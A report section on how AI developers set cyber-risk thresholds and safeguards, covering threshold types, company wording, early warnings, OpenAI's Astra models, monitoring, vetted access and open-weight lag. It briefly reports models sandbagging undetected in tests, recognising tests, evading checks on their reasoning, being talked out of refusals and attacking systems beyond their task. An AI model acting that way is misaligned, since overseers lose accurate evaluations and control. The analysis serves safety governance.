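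GovAI's model covers only worms that can't change their own code after release, so a new kind of worm is harder to fit into it. Scientific American reports that researchers have built a prototype worm around a freely available AI model and tested it on an isolated virtual network. The worm doesn't rely on a single weakness, so an attacker might not need an elite exploit to spread something like it. If such worms work outside the laboratory, a developer that tested only for elite exploits could miss the danger.

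## Thresholds and the safeguards they trigger

Developers set *thresholds* in advance to decide how they will respond to an estimate of harm. A threshold is a level of ability or risk at which a developer commits to testing a model further, adding safeguards or holding it back. Setting thresholds early matters because a company with a finished model to sell has strong reasons to find the risk acceptable.

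The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report separates two decisions. A developer uses an *enabling capability threshold* to decide whether a model could make extreme harm possible if released with no extra safeguards, and an *acceptable deployment threshold* to decide whether the same model can be released with safeguards in place. A model that could take over Northmere's network by itself might cross the enabling threshold, but the developer could still release it if refusals and monitoring kept the ticket fraudsters from using that ability.

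### Four types of threshold

The examples in this table are invented. The advantages and drawbacks come from the Frontier Model Forum.

| Type | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training used more than a set amount of computing | Easiest to measure | More computing doesn't always mean more risk |
| Capability | The model can build working exploits for a hardened browser | Closer to risk than compute, and easier to measure than risk | Tests may miss the skills that matter most |
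| Outcome | The model would contribute substantially to an attack that shuts six hospitals | Tied to real harm | Realistic scenarios are hard to define and test |
| Risk | The model adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack | Measures risk directly | Estimates of future risk are very uncertain |

A compute threshold would miss the improvement attackers get from running a cheap model inside a framework such as ARTEX. The Forum suggests using compute only to decide which models need a closer look, then comparing each of those with a reference model.

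Capability thresholds are the most common type of threshold for cyber risk. They can trigger safeguards for a model that would do little damage, because an attack requires more than capability. But a developer that waited for proof of damage would add safeguards only after an attack.

### Where developers largely agree

According to the Frontier Model Forum, most frameworks contain some version of two thresholds. One is reached when a model gives people with little training enough help to carry out sophisticated attacks. The other is reached when a model can automate a whole attack without human intervention.

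Developers are likely to have more up-to-date evidence about automation than about how much a model helps novices, because they can run each new model on a cyber range, while uplift studies take time and require volunteers.

The Forum lists five abilities that may indicate a model has crossed either threshold: planning attacks, discovering zero-days, writing complex malware, gaining higher privileges inside a system, and attacking a hardened target without human help. It recommends judging them together, but says it is still unclear what combination of evidence is enough.

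### How five developers word their thresholds

| Developer | Cyber threshold, in summary | Version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | *High*: removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. *Critical*: builds working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal | April 2025 |
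| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding zero-day exploit chains | As of January 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | As of January 2026 |
| Meta | *Cyber 1*: substantially lowers the barrier to, or cost of, a highly damaging attack. *Cyber 2*: automates the discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software. *Cyber 3*: enables highly damaging fraud, extortion and scams at scale | Version 2 |
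| Microsoft | *High*: meaningfully helps low-to-medium-skilled attackers carry out highly disruptive attacks. *Critical*: meaningfully helps low-skilled attackers find and exploit major flaws, or lets well-resourced experts use novel strategies against hardened targets | As of January 2026 |

The entries for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft show the wording the Forum recorded in January 2026, which may have changed since. OpenAI was still using the same definition of Critical in September.

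Meta has changed its wording since the Forum recorded it. Its older zero-day threshold covered flaws that a model could exploit before defenders found and patched them. Meta now describes flaws that would take expert teams an average of a month or more to find. All three of its cyber outcomes now require large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, which makes them harder to meet. Cyber 1 is easier to meet in one respect, because it assumes that victims have only typical security.

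The table also suggests that the companies agree less about non-experts than the Forum implies. Only Microsoft's thresholds mention low-skilled attackers. OpenAI's don't mention attackers, and Google DeepMind's threshold includes expected harm, which makes it partly a risk threshold. Meta distinguishes between low- and high-skilled attackers in its scenarios but not in its outcomes.

The thresholds are also meant for very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya caused about $10 billion of damage, so a repeat would fall well short of that definition. OpenAI says its other safety measures cover smaller harms.

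### "Significant", "hardened" and other judgements

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" leave thresholds to each company's judgement and make companies hard to compare. For example, if 10,000 novices attack companies and a new model raises their success rate from 1 to 3 per cent, successful attacks triple from 100 to 300. One developer could call that increase significant, while another could call it minor because 97 per cent of the novices still fail.

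The meaning of "hardened" also varies. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra could attack many hardened systems, while Irregular reported that the model had no success against fully hardened targets. A company that used the word as Irregular did might not have rated Astra as Critical.

Developers also have to choose what to compare a model with. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, gives a consistent standard, but it can hold back a careful developer while rivals release similar models. A moving baseline counts only the risk a model adds beyond that of models already available. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this can lead to "risk creep". If five developers release models one after another, and each model adds 10 per cent to the existing risk, each developer can call its own contribution small, but the total rises by 61 per cent.

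### Early warnings

An *early-warning capability* is a skill that suggests a model is close to gaining a more dangerous one. Detecting it gives the developer time to prepare safeguards before the model crosses the threshold. For example, Meta typically starts testing a model for cyber risks once the model reaches a certain level of ordinary coding ability.

Partial success at a dangerous task can also be a warning. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 as High rather than Critical because it found that the strongest versions could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits, but could not carry out whole attacks on hardened targets by themselves. A model that can produce the parts may need only better planning to combine them, and the next major model, Astra, built complete exploit chains.

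The warning has to come early enough to be useful. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. A developer that wanted three months' notice of a model scoring 76 per cent would have needed a warning threshold of 27 per cent or lower. OpenAI said publicly in December that some upcoming models might reach High, and the first such model arrived two months later.

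Early warnings also depend on models performing at full ability in tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers instructed it to. This makes a low score less reassuring, though it doesn't show that Astra underperformed in its ordinary tests. The Preparedness Framework addresses such underperformance by using better testing methods or assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability.

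### OpenAI's path from High to Critical

As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber risk in February 2026. It had taken a similar approach in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biological risk. In March 2026, it extended the High cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

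Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with High capability needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, but stressed that this was a preliminary assessment, not a classification. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's files.

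OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards throughout training. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it classified Astra as Critical and said its safeguards were sufficient for release.

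OpenAI therefore slowed parts of Astra's development but did not stop all of it. Whether that satisfied the framework depends on when the duty to halt begins. If it begins with a formal classification, OpenAI had several weeks to prepare safeguards before the duty applied. If a serious suspicion is enough, the smaller-scale work in August is harder to reconcile with the framework. A duty that begins only at classification gives companies a reason to classify late, although OpenAI published its suspicion and acted on it before it had to.

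### The evidence about Astra

Astra scored 100 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. OpenAI had doubts about Astra's result because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built the newer test on recent Chrome flaws.

The expert-led tests on a hardened browser and operating system were closer to the definition of Critical, which concerns unknown flaws in "many" hardened systems. But OpenAI's public account describes only a few targets, and the company had to judge how far the results would extend to other systems.

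The Michael Dukakis Institute objects that Critical is a threshold on OpenAI's own scale and that the company assesses its own models. The institute wants a registry that records which models have crossed important thresholds and on what evidence. AISI and Irregular have tested Astra independently, which partly answers the objection, but their results concern the model's capabilities and don't establish that OpenAI's Critical threshold means the same as Microsoft's.

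### What the Critical rating changed

OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to add vetted defenders later. The version for ordinary customers reviews code for security flaws but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI improved the systems around the model, including classifiers that look for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity. For Astra, it put more effort into training the model itself to refuse, and the refusal rate in its tests rose sharply.

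*Monitoring.* Astra's monitors check every task in which an outside customer's model uses tools, which OpenAI says takes significant computing power. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If the task is running through the API, which other companies' software uses to connect to the model, it stops. A new model of this kind must pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI staff can use it.

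OpenAI also says that, based on later tests, the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. That may be true, but the attack took place in a test that ran without those safeguards and for which OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals. This is a good argument for requiring controls during development.

### GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 5 November, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a specialised model for finding vulnerabilities and developing fixes. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that OpenAI rated it Critical and that researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. They also developed exploits with it for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

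In tests that tempted the model to attack systems outside its task, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds 99.93 per cent of the time, compared with 94.49 per cent for its predecessor. At those rates, if 1,200 agents each faced such a temptation once, about the number in the Hugging Face case, there would be about 66 violations with the older model and one with the newer. Even one agent could cause serious harm, so the tests still need to be isolated.

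OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. GPT-6.2 Astra also meets the Critical threshold, and OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. But according to the card, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company had to adjust the model's refusals after it became easier to talk out of refusing. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading some checks on its written reasoning.

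Even when a new model has stronger safeguards overall, some of them can get worse without changing the model's overall rating, so developers have to repeat the safeguard tests as well as the capability tests. The Zero Energy tests didn't measure the safeguards, because they were turned off. OpenAI says the public version has stricter limits and that its cybersecurity functions require separate vetting, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.

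### What refusals cost defenders, and vetted access

Stricter refusals also affect defenders. Harrow's administrator, for example, might want a proof of concept to check that the new patch protects the remote-access server. The public version of Astra would refuse to write one, while a criminal could ask an open-weight model.

*Vetted access* is meant to avoid this by giving approved defenders a more permissive model. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, and Red offers specialised cyber models for tasks such as testing exploits. The company published completion rates for the models available in August.

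| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Whether the figures make Blue almost useless depends on what the requests were, and two reports describe them differently. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes them as ordinary requests from defenders who analyse code or look for vulnerabilities. Shivam's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* says they involved building exploit chains, bypassing logins and gaining higher privileges. If Shivam is right, Blue users may get plenty of help with everyday defence but be refused almost every time on the most dangerous work.

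To join the programme, users must verify their identity, accept restrictions on use and make legal declarations. OpenAI also monitors their activity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reports that the company planned to require hardware security keys for individual accounts from September. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI limits high-risk Red tools to approved internet addresses. These measures make approved accounts harder to steal or misuse, but some risk remains. If the programme had 2,000 accounts and attackers took over one in 500 each year, they would gain access through four accounts a year.

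Vetted access works best for security companies and large organisations, because they can prove what they do and they have staff who can use the tools. A haulage firm with one administrator benefits mostly when a vetted researcher finds a flaw in software the firm uses, the software's maker releases a fix, and the firm installs it.

### The open-weight lag

Refusals, monitoring and vetted access all depend on the developer running the model. The main decision about an open-weight model therefore comes before release, because the developer can't recall the copies if it later discovers a dangerous ability.

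Peter Haigh of the NCSC says AISI's reporting suggests that open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier, according to Help Net Security. At that lag, an open-weight model comparable to Astra, which launched on 3 September 2026, would appear between early January and early March 2027. One comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between mid-March and mid-May. These dates are rough, because a model can match another's general ability without matching its cyber skills, and a developer might not release the model openly.

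If the estimated lag of four to six months is about right, OpenAI's restrictions on Astra mostly give defenders time. That is long enough to find and fix many flaws, especially if defenders have the stronger model first, but short for replacing a hospital's old laboratory equipment. Haigh advises organisations to patch within hours rather than days, and to take internet-facing systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them.

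The lag also affects moving baselines. Once anyone can download a model as capable as Astra, some attackers would switch to a company's hosted version if it were still easier to use or cheaper. The company would then be wrong to argue that, because the downloadable model exists, its own version adds little risk and needs fewer safeguards.

### Putting a probability on a threshold

OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out Critical might have meant a 5 or a 50 per cent chance. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026) argues for probabilistic thresholds and proposes combining the evidence with Bayesian networks, the kind of diagram Murray and colleagues used.

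An invented example illustrates the appeal. Suppose that releasing a Critical model without extra safeguards would cause $20 billion of expected harm, and that safeguards which prevent this harm would cost $500 million in delays and lost business. The safeguards are worth their cost if the chance that the model is Critical is above 2.5 per cent:

$500 million ÷ $20 billion = 2.5 per cent

A developer that waited until it was sure would therefore wait much too long. The calculation supports OpenAI's decision to act on GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra before it had proof. A company has to state how sure it is to use the calculation.

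The weakness is the estimate of harm. In the study by Murray and colleagues, estimates from human experts and Claude could differ more than tenfold. If the expected harm in this example were $2 billion instead of $20 billion, the break-even chance would rise to 25 per cent. A developer that put the chance at 10 per cent would then add the safeguards on the higher estimate but not on the lower one. A company under commercial pressure could also choose the experts or assumptions that gave it the answer it wanted, and the result would look more objective than a judgement based on the word "significant".

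Probabilities are therefore more useful for now as an addition to capability thresholds than as a replacement. A developer could keep a rule that certain test results always trigger safeguards, and also publish its estimated probability that a model is over the threshold and which results would change that estimate. Outsiders could then check whether the developer acted consistently from one model to the next.
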